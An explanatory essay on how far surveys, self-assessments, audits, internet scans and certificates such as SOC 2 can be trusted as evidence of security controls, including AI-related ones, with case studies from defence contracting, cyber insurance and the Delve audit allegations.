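The published percentages limit how high the share with practices could be among firms using AI. Of the 31% of UK businesses interested in AI, 24% had practices, which is about 7.4% of all UK businesses. If none of the firms that were only considering AI had practices, all of that 7.4% came from the 25% that had adopted AI or were adopting it, and the share among them was 30%. If all of it came from the 21% that had finished adopting some tools, the share among those firms was 35%. The same interviews can therefore be reported as "7% of UK businesses", "24% of those interested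 in AI" or, at most, "35% of those using it".

The Forum's survey has the opposite problem because it put the question to every respondent, including any that deploy no AI. Those organisations have nothing to assess and will tend to answer no, which lowers the share reporting an assessment. In the Wiz survey, 87% of organisations used AI services in the cloud and 13% had the specialised tools. If all the organisations with the tools used these services, they made up 15% of AI users.

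### What a margin of error covers

If Wiz's 100 respondents were a random sample, a standard formula would give the margin of error for its 13% result. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n*, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Here that is 1.96 × √(0.13 × 0.87/100), or about 6.6 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 6% to 20%.

That range is meaningful only if participants were chosen at random. The formula describes how much results would vary across repeated random draws of 100 names from the full list of organisations. A convenience sample consists of whoever was easy to reach, not a draw from such a list. Some organisations had no chance of taking part, others had a good chance, and nobody knows how those chances relate to the answer. There is no evidence that the Wiz survey chose its participants at random, so it should be treated as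 a convenience sample.

Suppose that 5% of all organisations use the specialised tools, and that their staff are three times as likely as others to take a survey on AI security. The survey would then find about 14%, close to what Wiz reported. Surveying 10,000 people would still give about 14%, but with a margin of error below one point, so the wrong answer would look precise. A survey can also understate adoption. If a vendor mostly reaches potential customers who lack the tools, so that users are half as likely to take part, a result of 13% would mean the true share is 23%.

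The Wiz sample has a smaller flaw too. Its 100 respondents came from 96 organisations, so a few organisations answered more than once.

The margin-of-error formula can be used for a probability sample like DSIT's, with adjustments. Weighting reduces precision, so DSIT's sample of 2,112 businesses is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,376. DSIT therefore gives a margin of 2.6 percentage points for results near 50%. The 24% figure comes from a question that fewer businesses were asked. If the loss of precision is similar for them, the margin for that figure is about 4 points.

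Refusals weaken even this design. Only 7% of the records that Ipsos used led to a completed interview, or 13% after adjusting for unusable and ineligible ones. If businesses with AI practices were twice as likely to agree to an interview, the true share behind the 24% would be 14%. DSIT points out that a low response rate shows only that bias is possible, and that earlier research often found little connection between response rates and bias. That is fair, but no margin of error includes this risk. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) found the statistics clear and insightful overall, but criticised how DSIT communicates uncertainty and told it to state the margin of error plainly.

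### Did AI security checks nearly double in a year?

The World Economic Forum's 64% attracted attention largely because the figure a year earlier was 37%. The Forum concludes that more organisations are introducing structured processes to manage AI securely. SC Media's *Security risk assessments for AI tools nearly double* made the stronger claim that the number of organisations assessing their AI tools had nearly doubled. Among the Forum's respondents, the number who said yes rose more than fourfold, from about 119 to about 515, because the sample was much bigger, so only the share can be compared between the two years.

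Most of the people behind the second figure didn't answer the first survey. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025* (2025) had 321 qualified respondents from a pool covering 57 countries, and the next edition had 804 from 92 countries. Even if all 321 responded again, 483 of the 804 were new. The Forum doesn't describe either survey as following a fixed group of organisations.

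Chance alone can't explain the rise. It was 27 points, and the margin of error on the difference would be about 6 points if both samples were random. Three other explanations are harder to dismiss.

The mix of respondents may have changed. If, for example, 80% of well-resourced organisations and 25% of the rest assessed their AI tools, increasing the well-resourced share of the sample from 22% to 71% would raise the total from 37% to 64% with no change in anyone's behaviour. A shift that large is implausible, so the mix probably doesn't explain the whole rise, but a shift a third of that size would still explain nine of the 27 points.

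The answer options may also matter. The 2026 report lists four options for 2026 but shows the 2025 result only as yes or no. Some people in the earlier survey may not have counted a single review as a process. If so, the comparable figure for 2026 would be closer to the 40% who review periodically, and most of the rise would disappear.

The spread of AI could also have raised the share without making anyone more careful. An organisation with no AI tools in 2024 would probably have answered no. If it bought some in 2025 and put them through its usual software checks, it would have answered yes.

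Some real increase seems likely because many organisations adopted AI between the two surveys, but its size is unknown. The Forum could narrow the range of plausible sizes by publishing the change among organisations that answered both surveys, or by reweighting the 2026 sample to match the earlier one. DSIT's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026) reports on a study designed to answer questions like this by surveying organisations over several years.

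The UK government's security surveys from 2012 to 2015 used a self-selecting online sample with more large businesses in it, so DSIT says they can't be compared with the current series. The AI questions are new in the 2025/2026 edition, so they have no trend yet.

### Why costs are harder to survey than controls

*Sex, Lies and Cybercrime Surveys* (2011), by the Microsoft researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, is the best-known critique of security surveys and focuses on estimates of the cost of cybercrime. The title refers to surveys in which men report far more female partners than women report male ones. The averages should match in a population with equal numbers of men and women, but a few men who claim enormous numbers can produce much of the difference.

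Florêncio and Herley argue that surveys of cybercrime losses have the same weakness in a worse form. A small number of victims suffer most of the losses, so even a sample that is representative of the population can misrepresent losses. Researchers also rarely verify what respondents claim. If 1,000 people stand in for 200 million adults, each answer counts 200,000 times, and one person who invents a loss of $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national total. Nobody can report a loss below zero, so no opposite error cancels it out. Because victims are few, the estimate depends on a handful of people, and it can change a lot if victims are more or less willing than others to take part.

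DSIT stopped publishing average costs in the 2025/2026 edition of its survey because a few extreme cases dominate them. Among businesses that had suffered a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the most disruptive one was £0, while the top 5% of cases started at £4,000. DSIT also advises against using its cost figures to calculate a national total.

Adoption questions allow only a yes or no, so one false answer moves the Wiz result by one point and the DSIT total by a small fraction of a point. The argument about extreme values therefore doesn't apply to them, but the other two objections do. Nobody verified the answers in any of the four surveys, and a firm's willingness to take part may depend on whether it has the control.

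Mistaken answers also distort low percentages more than high ones. Suppose 5% of firms have a control, and 8% of the rest say they do because they misunderstand the question. The survey will report nearly 13%, and most of the yes answers will be wrong. Firms that have the control but say no can't offset this, because only 5% of firms have it. A low adoption figure can therefore be too high, even if it looks like a frank admission.

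### What vendor surveys do well

Official statistics are slow to cover new subjects. Kiteworks had published its results by June 2025, two months before Ipsos began the first round of interviews that included AI. DSIT released the results of that round in April 2026. Ten months is a long time in AI, and a buyer who waited for the better survey would have had no figure during that time.

Vendors can also ask for more detail. The DSIT survey covers all of cyber security in about 24 minutes, so it has room for only two questions on AI, one about security. DSIT dropped a third after test interviews, partly because of the questionnaire's length. The answers show how many businesses have practices for AI risks but not what those practices are. Kiteworks and Wiz asked which measures people used. Governments can do this too if they pay for a separate study. For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey*,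 IFF Research asked businesses in key sectors how they secure the AI they deploy.

The best reason to read a vendor's survey is that it can reach specialists. Wiz questioned 100 cloud architects, engineers and security leaders, who are likelier than a small-business owner to know what tenant isolation is (keeping each customer's data and systems separate in a shared cloud). DSIT interviewed 155 large businesses, and at roughly 60 of them the respondent worked in IT. DSIT acknowledges that its survey may offer limited insight into the more sophisticated problems of large companies. Its larger sample also adds little precision, since even a perfect random sample of 155 would have a margin of error of about 8 points on a result near 50%, compared with 10 points for a random sample of 100.

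Vendor surveys are more useful for comparing answers within one sample than for estimating how common a practice is nationally. In the Wiz survey, 53% of respondents used secure development practices and 13% used specialised AI tools. Selection bias would have to affect the two answers very differently to reverse their order, so general measures were probably more common than specialised tools among organisations like these. The survey doesn't establish that 13% of all organisations use the specialised tools.

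### Questions to ask of any survey

Publishers often leave out details of a survey's method for ordinary reasons such as lack of space, and may supply them on request. Until they do, the reader has to decide what conclusions the figure can support without those details.

1. **How did people come to take part?** If the publisher doesn't explain, assume a convenience sample. Write "17% of 461 respondents" instead of "17% of companies", and ignore any margin of error.
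2. **How large are the organisations, and did anyone weight the answers?** Without this, the figure can't be applied to small businesses or compared with another survey's.
3. **What jobs do the respondents have?** A result with no job titles may mix people who run a control with people who have vaguely heard of it.
4. **What were the exact question and answer options?** If they are missing, use the least demanding meaning that fits a high figure and the most demanding one that fits a low figure. "Has a process" may mean one informal review, and "lacks AI-specific controls" may mean that the firm hasn't bought a particular kind of product.
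5. **Who is in the base?** Look for organisations that don't use AI and people who answered "don't know". If the report doesn't show where they went, work out the result with and without them, as far as the published numbers allow. When the two results would lead to different decisions, the figure can't settle the matter.
6. **Who paid?** An interested sponsor is a reason to look hard at the definition of the control. If no sponsor is named anywhere, find another source.
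7. **For a trend, did the same organisations answer the same question?** If the publisher doesn't say so, treat the results as two separate surveys. Give both percentages with their sample sizes, and don't write that adoption "doubled".

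## Comparing what organisations report with what checks find

Nobody verified the answers in the surveys above, so those figures depend on organisations describing their own controls correctly. They can get this wrong without anyone lying. Suppose a questionnaire asks a hospital group whether its AI agents have to log in before they open patient records. The manager who fills it in may not know, but tick yes because she assumes someone set that up. She may have read the policy that requires a login and believe it is being followed. Or she may know that the two systems she works with require a login, but not that the one radiology bought last spring doesn't. If she is still unsure, she may tick yes because that is the answer she would expect from a responsible hospital.

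Respondents who are purely guessing can err in either direction. Those who assume the policy is followed, count partial coverage as full or give the expected answer tend to say a control is in place when it is not.

When a contract or an insurance policy depends on the answer, some people will knowingly claim a control they don't have, and a reader of the form can't tell their answer from an honest one. To find out how large the errors are, someone has to inspect the controls that organisations report. The best-documented cases come from American defence contracting and cyber insurance.

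### Defence contractors' scores

The US Department of Defense requires contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information to meet 110 security requirements, which NIST publishes as SP 800-171. They cover areas such as login access, incident handling and fixing known weaknesses. Each contractor scores itself and posts the result in a government database. The score starts at 110 and drops by between one and five points for each unmet requirement, so a company that met none of the requirements would score −203.

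A government unit, the Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC), checks some of these scores. It ranks assessments by the confidence they give: a self-assessment is only "basic", a review of the contractor's documents gives medium confidence, and high confidence requires assessors to look over employees' shoulders and validate the controls (DIBCAC, 2020). Partial implementation mostly earns no credit, so a contractor that closes unused accounts on nine of its ten systems loses as many points as one that never closes any. This rule is harsh, and an honest self-assessor could easily make a mistake in applying it.

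In about 2022, John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the unit, said that 25% of the roughly 300 contractors government assessors had examined since 2019 met all 110 requirements (Federal News Network, *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*). He said the database, which then held about 20,000 companies, showed the opposite, with many scores that were "very, very, very high".

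This comparison gives only a rough idea of how accurate the companies' scores were. A contractor that meets 109 of the requirements scores at least 105, which is very high, but still counts among the 75% that fell short. Measuring the error would require each company's posted and assessed scores, and Ellis gave only the pass rate. The 300 contractors may also not have been typical.

The Pentagon's auditors have looked more closely at far fewer companies. For a 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General picked 26 of 12,075 contractors without random sampling and assessed nine of them. The other 17 dropped out for reasons such as an expired contract or keeping no sensitive information on their own systems. The auditors added a tenth contractor from an earlier review. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, this audit found that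 contractors did not implement the requirements consistently, and the Pentagon responded by creating a programme to verify compliance. In a later audit of military-research contractors, the DoD Office of Inspector General found five that did not use automated controls to restrict removable media and four that left inactive accounts open. The auditors said this happened because the officials who managed the contracts had not verified compliance. These samples are too small to yield a percentage for the industry, but the findings are based on inspections of the contractors' systems.

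Contractors' confidence in their scores is a poor substitute for inspection. SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* describes a July 2026 survey of 273 contractors, in which 96% were confident that their score would withstand review but only 60% reported having a current score on file. At least 36% were therefore confident without reporting a current score. In August, Cybersecurity Dive covered a survey of 302 contractors by the consulting firm CyberSheath. Of those that had submitted a score, 65% were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, down from 89% a year earlier, while their average score rose from 33 to 51. Perhaps contractors trusted their own scoring less as they learned more about the requirements, which would make falling confidence a good sign.

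CyberSheath's earlier results are also hard to reconcile with the government database. Its respondents' average score in 2022 was −25, around the time Ellis was complaining about very high scores. Different companies may have answered, or companies may have been franker with a consultant than with a customer.

Independent reviews were supposed to replace much of this guesswork, but in July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the phase of its programme that required them, citing cost, and left self-assessment in force. CyberSheath found that 63% of contractors that had already gone through an independent review passed at the first attempt. Companies usually prepare before booking a review, so contractors in general would probably do worse.

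### Two scores that were badly wrong

For two contractors, both the posted score and the checked score are public because the Justice Department pursued the companies under the False Claims Act, which penalises anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for government money.

| Contractor | Score it reported | Score after a check | Who checked | Gap | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MORSECORP | 104 (January 2021) | −142 (July 2022) | Outside consultant | 246 points | $4.6 million |
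| LOGZONE | 110 (October 2021) | −170 (February 2024) | Government assessors | 280 points | $507,144 |

MORSECORP admitted the facts of its case, so they are unusually solid. A score of 104 leaves room for at most six unmet requirements, but the consultant found that the company failed 78% of the requirements, or about 86, according to The Record. In the three years before it reported the 104, the company had also lacked a complete written plan describing the systems that the requirements covered, according to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company could conceivably have believed the score when it first reported it. But it left the 104 in the database for eleven months after the consultant's report had shown it to be wrong, and corrected it only three months after investigators had served a subpoena.

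LOGZONE, a logistics firm with two Navy contracts, admitted nothing, and the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act* states that the claims are allegations only. Some controls could have lapsed in the 28 months between the perfect score and the assessment, but the government alleges that the failures began in May 2021, before the company posted its score. Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) reports that LOGZONE received $682,193 under the contracts in the period at issue. The settlement equals about three-quarters of that sum.

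Gaps of this size, and even a score of −170, don't necessarily mean that a company had almost no security. Partial implementation earns so little credit that a firm could apply every control to most of its systems and still score far below zero. The assessors were right to score it that way, since an intruder needs only one unprotected system.

The two settlements show how long a false score can remain uncorrected, but not how common false scores are, because the Justice Department has reason to pick cases with large, provable gaps. The roughly 300 assessments that Ellis described amounted to 1.5% of the companies in the database over about three years. A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case and received $851,000 of the settlement. In the LOGZONE case, the government's own assessment exposed the gap, and Arnold & Porter noticed no sign of a whistleblower.

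Enforcement has also reached large companies. Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September 2026 to pay about $2 million over allegations that one of its units had not met a defence contract's security requirements, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement*. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that the Justice Department maintains it can act even if no attack has taken place.

### An insurer's question about administrators

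Insurers ask about security controls before they sell a cyber policy, but may investigate the answers only after a claim. In the spring of 2022, Travelers insured International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. Travelers asked on the application form whether ICS required multifactor authentication "for administrative or privileged access", and ICS answered yes, according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. In May, attackers got into ICS's servers and installed ransomware.

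The law firm Browne Jacobson explains that Travelers then investigated and alleged that ICS had used multifactor authentication only on its firewall, not on its servers or other systems. If so, ICS reported partial coverage as full. Travelers sued that July, saying it would not have issued the policy if it had known, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

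ICS could have answered yes honestly, because administrators did need a second proof of identity to log in to the firewall and the form didn't ask about every system. Another law firm, Taft, thought Travelers might struggle to win in court. The court never ruled on the dispute, because seven weeks after the suit both sides agreed to void the policy from its first day (Insurance Journal, 2022). ICS lost its cover for the attack, and Travelers learned which systems the control protected only after the ransomware had got past it.

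An insured company can end up in such a dispute without lying. Discussing an earlier dispute between the insurer Columbia and its customer Cottage Health, the lawyer John Buchanan suggested negotiating policies so that the insurer can cancel only for intentional misrepresentation. Without such a clause, an honest mistake on the form may have the same consequences as a deliberate false statement.

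### Controls that nobody has checked

Most reported controls are never checked by an assessor or an insurer's investigator. In DSIT's random-sample survey of UK businesses, 24% reported having controls in all five areas of Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme for basic protections such as firewalls and malware defences. (This figure is separate from the 24% of businesses using or considering AI that manage its cyber risks.) Only 5% of businesses held the scheme's certificate, compared with 35% of large businesses.

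At least four in five of the businesses that report all five controls have no certificate, so their claims rest on their own word, though they may still be true. The survey therefore doesn't show that 19% of businesses wrongly believe they are protected. A business may have the controls but no certificate because certification takes money and paperwork, or because it doesn't know the scheme exists. Only 17% of businesses recognised the scheme's name when interviewers mentioned it, so at least 7% of all businesses report all five controls and have never heard of the certificate. The 5% figure for certification is also self-reported, but it is more specific because a business either has a certificate or doesn't.

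### Scanning AI systems from outside

All these cases come from general cybersecurity. The reasons for misreporting should also apply to AI, because much the same people fill in the forms, and they often know less about the AI they are describing, sometimes lacking even a full list of their AI agents. The size of the gap doesn't carry over, because LOGZONE's error could be measured at 280 points only against its customer's 110 written requirements and scoring guide. A question such as "Do you have AI-specific controls?" has no comparable requirements or guide.

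Internet scans can measure a few AI controls without relying on what organisations report. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for hosting AI models on one's own machine. Ollama has no built-in login. When installed directly, it accepts requests only from the same computer, but a common packaged version accepts them from the network. Strangers can then use or delete the model unless a firewall blocks them. The researchers contacted every public IPv4 address (the older, more common type) each day for a year. They found 10,473 exposed servers on the first day and 16,059 on the last. Over the whole year they found exposed servers at 152,137 different addresses, 26% of which appeared on only one day.

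Companies can't skew this result as they could a survey, but the scan finds only unprotected servers. It doesn't detect Ollama servers behind a firewall or a proper login page, so the 16,059 can't be turned into a share of companies that protect their models. The scan also misses servers on newer IPv6 addresses or unusual ports, and an address seldom reveals whether a server belongs to a business or an individual.

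Repeated scans can also show whether a drop in outdated software comes from patching. After the release of a fix for one flaw, which let intruders bypass authentication, the share of exposed servers running an older version fell from 61% to 41% within two months. But Xu and colleagues followed individual addresses and found that at most 2.9% of those with any of five known flaws had upgraded by the end of the study. Even among addresses that stayed online, the upgraded share was at most about 8%. The improvement came mainly from turnover, as 30% to 65% of the old servers disappeared, depending on the flaw, and new ones arrived with newer software. Some operators may have rebuilt an updated server at a new address, which the researchers would have counted as one departure and one arrival, so the true patching rate was probably somewhat higher.

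Servers that connect AI agents to tools and data are closer to what companies make claims about. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for these connections. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live MCP servers through two security search engines and sent each a standard opening request. They report that 40.55% offered their tools without authentication. This scan does support a percentage because it also detects servers that require a login, though it misses those on private networks.

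A second study's figure seems much worse, partly because it counts every server without OAuth, a standard way to grant a program access to an account without giving it the password. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 MCP servers in July and found that 91.8% lacked OAuth. Servers without OAuth can still restrict access in other ways. Another 29% of the servers in the larger study used a fixed token or key instead, so by Padilla's measure that study's result would be about 70%. The remaining 22-point difference probably reflects which servers each researcher found and could test. Padilla searched eleven sources, several of them sites where developers share their projects, and audited 414 of the 640 servers he confirmed.

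Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the unauthenticated servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. However, one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, from which anyone could retrieve more than 5,000 records. Its owner might well have reported in a survey, in good faith, that the system was internal.

The same researchers also ran full tests of the logins on 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, a stranger could register their own return address and collect a user's login code by getting that user to click a link and approve access. All 119 operators could have truthfully said that they required authentication. The result doesn't extend to all 2,428 OAuth servers in the study, because strict corporate access controls kept the researchers out of 316 of them, and those were probably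 among the better protected.

None of these researchers asked the systems' owners what controls they thought they had. The scans therefore show that many AI systems have missing or weak controls, but not how often their owners report otherwise.

### Asking for an answer that somebody can check

Statements of confidence, such as those from the 96% of contractors, are the least trustworthy answers. A perfect score or an unqualified yes is only slightly more trustworthy when the respondent would lose money by answering no and a check is unlikely. A dated count from the person who runs the system is considerably better, because that person has to look before answering and could be caught giving a wrong number. Admissions of specific gaps are usually the most reliable self-reports, provided the respondent gains nothing by making them.

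A buyer or survey designer can get better answers by asking about exceptions, numbers and dates:

| Usual question | Question with a checkable answer |
|---|---|
| Do you require multifactor authentication for administrators? | On which systems can an administrator still log in with only a password? |
| Do the servers that your agents connect to require authentication? | How many such servers do you run, and how many responded when you last sent a request without credentials? |
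| Do you keep your model servers up to date? | Which version is each server running today? |
| Do you log your agents' actions? | Can you send us one agent's log for a date that we choose? |
| Do you meet the standard? | Which requirements did you fail at the last assessment, who carried it out, and when? |

Respondents also need a "we don't know" option, or those who are guessing will answer yes. If Travelers had asked ICS to list the systems that an administrator could access with only a password, someone at ICS would have had to check the servers before signing the form.

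## Reading security certificates and vendor documents

When a buyer asks a vendor which security requirements it failed last year, the vendor will often reply with a certificate or a link to a "trust page" of badges. These can be better evidence than a ticked box because someone outside the company may have looked at its controls, but a badge doesn't show what that person looked at.

### What each document attests

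A SOC 2 report is the document that American business customers most often ask software companies for. In it, a licensed accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls over customer data, under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The examination always covers security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on one date. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

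A SOC 2 report is not, strictly speaking, a certificate. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* points out that SOC 2 examinations never use the word "compliance", so "SOC 2 compliant" is a marketing phrase. The company being examined also proposes its own controls within the AICPA's general criteria, so two companies with clean reports can have quite different controls.

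ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It requires a company to assess its risks, choose controls, assign responsibility for them and review the results. An outside certification body audits this system and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with shorter audits in between. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. An auditor might check that a company tests its chatbot for dangerous answers and acts on what it finds. But the auditor doesn't have to test the chatbot directly, and the standard sets no maximum failure rate.

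Two newer schemes are specific to AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, and also arranges insurance for them. The Cloud Security Alliance runs STAR for AI, a public registry with two levels.

| Document | Issuer | Design of controls | Operation over time | Behaviour of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Accounting firm | Yes, on one date | No | No |
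| SOC 2 Type II | Accounting firm | Yes | Yes, for a stated period | Only if a listed control concerns it |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Certification body | Yes | Partly, through samples at each audit | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certification body | Yes, for managing AI | Partly, through samples at each audit | Indirectly, through the company's own tests |
| AIUC-1 | Outside auditor | Yes | Partly, through repeat tests | Yes, through technical tests of the agent |
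| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The company itself | Self-reported | Self-reported | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Certification body, through ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | As for ISO/IEC 42001 | As for ISO/IEC 42001 |

The AICPA and AIUC launched a joint certification in October 2026 that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell (2026), in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Because that description comes from the sellers, a buyer should still ask for the test results and a list of the attacks the testers tried.

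Ordinary SOC 2 reports may also cover AI more fully in future. The AICPA has drafted new criteria for them, which are open for comment until 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). KPMG expects the new criteria to address AI. The AICPA has separately proposed changes to how companies describe the system under examination (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026). Until the AICPA adopts these changes, a buyer can't assume that a SOC 2 report covers AI.

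### How to read one

These checks require the SOC 2 report itself, not just the badge. Companies restrict these reports to customers and others with a reason to see them, so a buyer usually has to ask for a copy and sign a confidentiality agreement. The checks below are ordered so that the quickest reasons to stop reading come near the top.

1. Check the issuer. Only a licensed accounting firm can issue a SOC 2 report, and state boards keep public lists of licences. An ISO certificate should name the accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, that has assessed the certification body's competence. Accreditation applies to particular standards, so a body that has it for ISO/IEC 27001 may lack it for ISO/IEC 42001.
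2. Find the scope. In a SOC 2 report it is in the system description, which the company writes. An ISO certificate has a scope line, and a separate Statement of Applicability lists the controls that the company applies or leaves out.
3. Look at the dates. A Type II period has always ended by the time anybody reads the report. Companies often cover the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, which is a self-report.
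4. Read the exceptions. A "qualified" opinion means that the auditor found a problem serious enough to limit the conclusion, but a clean opinion can also sit above a table with several failed tests. Check how the auditor tested each control. The Journal of Accountancy article warns that rushed reports may rely too heavily on asking the client.
5. Look for excluded subcontractors. Auditors call this a "carve-out", and it commonly applies to the cloud host. For an AI product, it may also apply to the company that runs the model. The report should list what it assumes these companies do, along with the controls that customers must operate themselves.
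6. Search for the AI product by name. If it's there, see whether any control concerns what the AI can read and do, or whether they all concern the servers underneath.

A clean test result also proves less when the auditor checks only a sample. Suppose an auditor picks 25 former employees at random and finds that the company closed all their accounts on time. At 95% confidence, the company could still be failing to close accounts on time for up to 11% of departing employees.

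### A true report behind a false claim

Suppose a payroll software company launches an AI assistant in September 2026. To answer managers' questions, the assistant reads salary records and sends them to a model that another company runs. The sales slide reads, "Our AI assistant is SOC 2 certified, so your salary data is safe."

The company has a Type II report from a reputable accounting firm, with a clean opinion. The report covers the payroll platform from 1 January to 30 June. It excludes the cloud host. It doesn't mention a model provider because the company didn't have one at the time. The auditor noted one exception: two of 25 former employees had kept their accounts for more than a week after leaving.

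This report can't support the slide, even if everything in it is true, because the assistant didn't exist when the auditor did the testing. Adding the assistant to next year's report may not be enough either. The auditor might confirm that only authorised engineers can change the assistant's settings, but a buyer also needs to know whether a manager can prompt it to reveal a colleague's salary.

If the assistant uses the platform's database and login system, the report still gives the buyer decent evidence about those parts. An honest slide would say that an independent firm found the payroll platform's security controls effective from January to June but did not examine the assistant. The buyer could also ask for a demonstration of the assistant in which someone logs in as a manager and tries to get another team's salaries.

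### The Delve allegations

All this assumes that the auditor did the work. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of companies held SOC 2 reports that were not based on real audit work.

Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar founded Delve in 2023 after dropping out of MIT. The company sells software that helps other companies prepare for security audits, and promised to cut that work from months to days. Investors valued it at $300 million.

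In December 2025, someone emailed hundreds of Delve's customers, claiming that the company had left a spreadsheet of their audit reports publicly accessible and that the reports were fraudulent. Kaushik confirmed that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports, but denied that anything was wrong with the audits. DeepDelver (2026) then published an analysis of the leaked files, *Delve*. The pseudonymous author worked for one of Delve's customers and had compared notes with other customers.

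The leak contained 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them shared the same oddly worded sentence about endpoint security. All 259 Type II reports had identical tests and results, down to a missing word. According to each one, the auditor could not test certain controls because the company had had no security incidents, no significant changes in key staff and no departing customers. Some drafts still had blanks for the customer's description and signature but already contained the auditor's verdict.

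The shared sentence is the weakest of this evidence, since customers of one platform may well use the same template policies. The identical results are much harder to explain, because even if 95% of such companies go three months without losing a customer, the chance that all 259 would is about one in 590,000. The ready-made verdicts are stronger evidence still, because an auditor can't have tested a system that nobody had described.

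But the files were drafts, so they don't by themselves show whether the auditors replaced the ready-made results before signing. DeepDelver alleges that the auditors simply signed, and that two firms handled more than 99% of Delve's customers over six months. DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied fake board minutes and marked security training as complete for employees who had never done it. The author admits that their own company accepted inaccurate policies and kept quiet when these led it to give its customers false answers. That admission is more credible because it goes against the author's interest, although anonymity reduced the risk of making it.

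Delve denies faking evidence. It says it provides templates and helps customers organise their evidence, and that independent, licensed firms issue the reports. An outside firm's signature doesn't establish who wrote a report's tests and conclusions, so the main question remains open. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" and blamed a cyberattack, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

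According to Observatorio Global UDLAP's summary of TechCrunch's reporting, Kaushik conceded that Delve "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, and the company said it was removing substandard audit firms from its network. Development Corporate reports that Accorp, one of the two firms DeepDelver named, has denied any affiliation with Delve.

Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, dropped it from its directory in early April. Kocalar called this "parting ways". Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* quotes a leaked message in which Y Combinator's chief executive reportedly said he had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. By then DeepDelver had also accused Delve of passing off another Y Combinator company's open-source software as its own, so the removal doesn't show how Y Combinator judged the audits.

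Customers also left Delve. LiteLLM makes software that routes requests to different AI models, and its website described it as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified", TechInformed reports. Delve had handled the certification work. In late March, credential-stealing malware hit LiteLLM's open-source version. Days later the company announced that it would recertify with Delve's competitor Vanta (Dholakia, in *LiteLLM + Vanta*), and its technology chief said it would choose its own auditor, according to DigitalToday. LiteLLM later announced its new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. The malware attack doesn't show that the old report was false, since companies with genuine reports also get attacked. Wispr Flow, another customer, says in *Our path to a new, independent audit* that it checked whether its new auditor was independent of its new compliance platform before signing.

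No court or regulator appears to have made a finding against Delve by early December 2026. A class action naming Delve reached a federal court in California on 21 April, according to *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* by WeMoral, which sells whistleblowing software. The lawsuit is another set of allegations. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* reports that the AICPA has told its reviewers to treat SOC 2 work as "nonconforming" if reports, risk assessments and tests are identical across clients. If the signed Delve reports match the drafts, they would seem to be nonconforming. The article doesn't name Delve, and the AICPA has not announced any finding about the reports of Delve's customers.

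### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Whatever happened at Delve, assessors throughout the industry have an incentive to be lenient, because the company under assessment chooses and pays them. An assessor who finds too many problems or takes too long can lose the client to a less strict competitor.

Compliance platforms add to this pressure. Some have built networks of accounting firms, often small ones, and send them customers. A strict auditor in such a network risks losing all the clients the platform sends, which would hurt a small firm far more than losing a single fee. Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, complained in February 2026 that these vendors were trying to dictate how auditors work without understanding the professional standards. The platforms answer that they make SOC 2 cheaper and more accessible. They have a point, because pulling records directly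 from a client's systems is faster than collecting screenshots, and probably more reliable.

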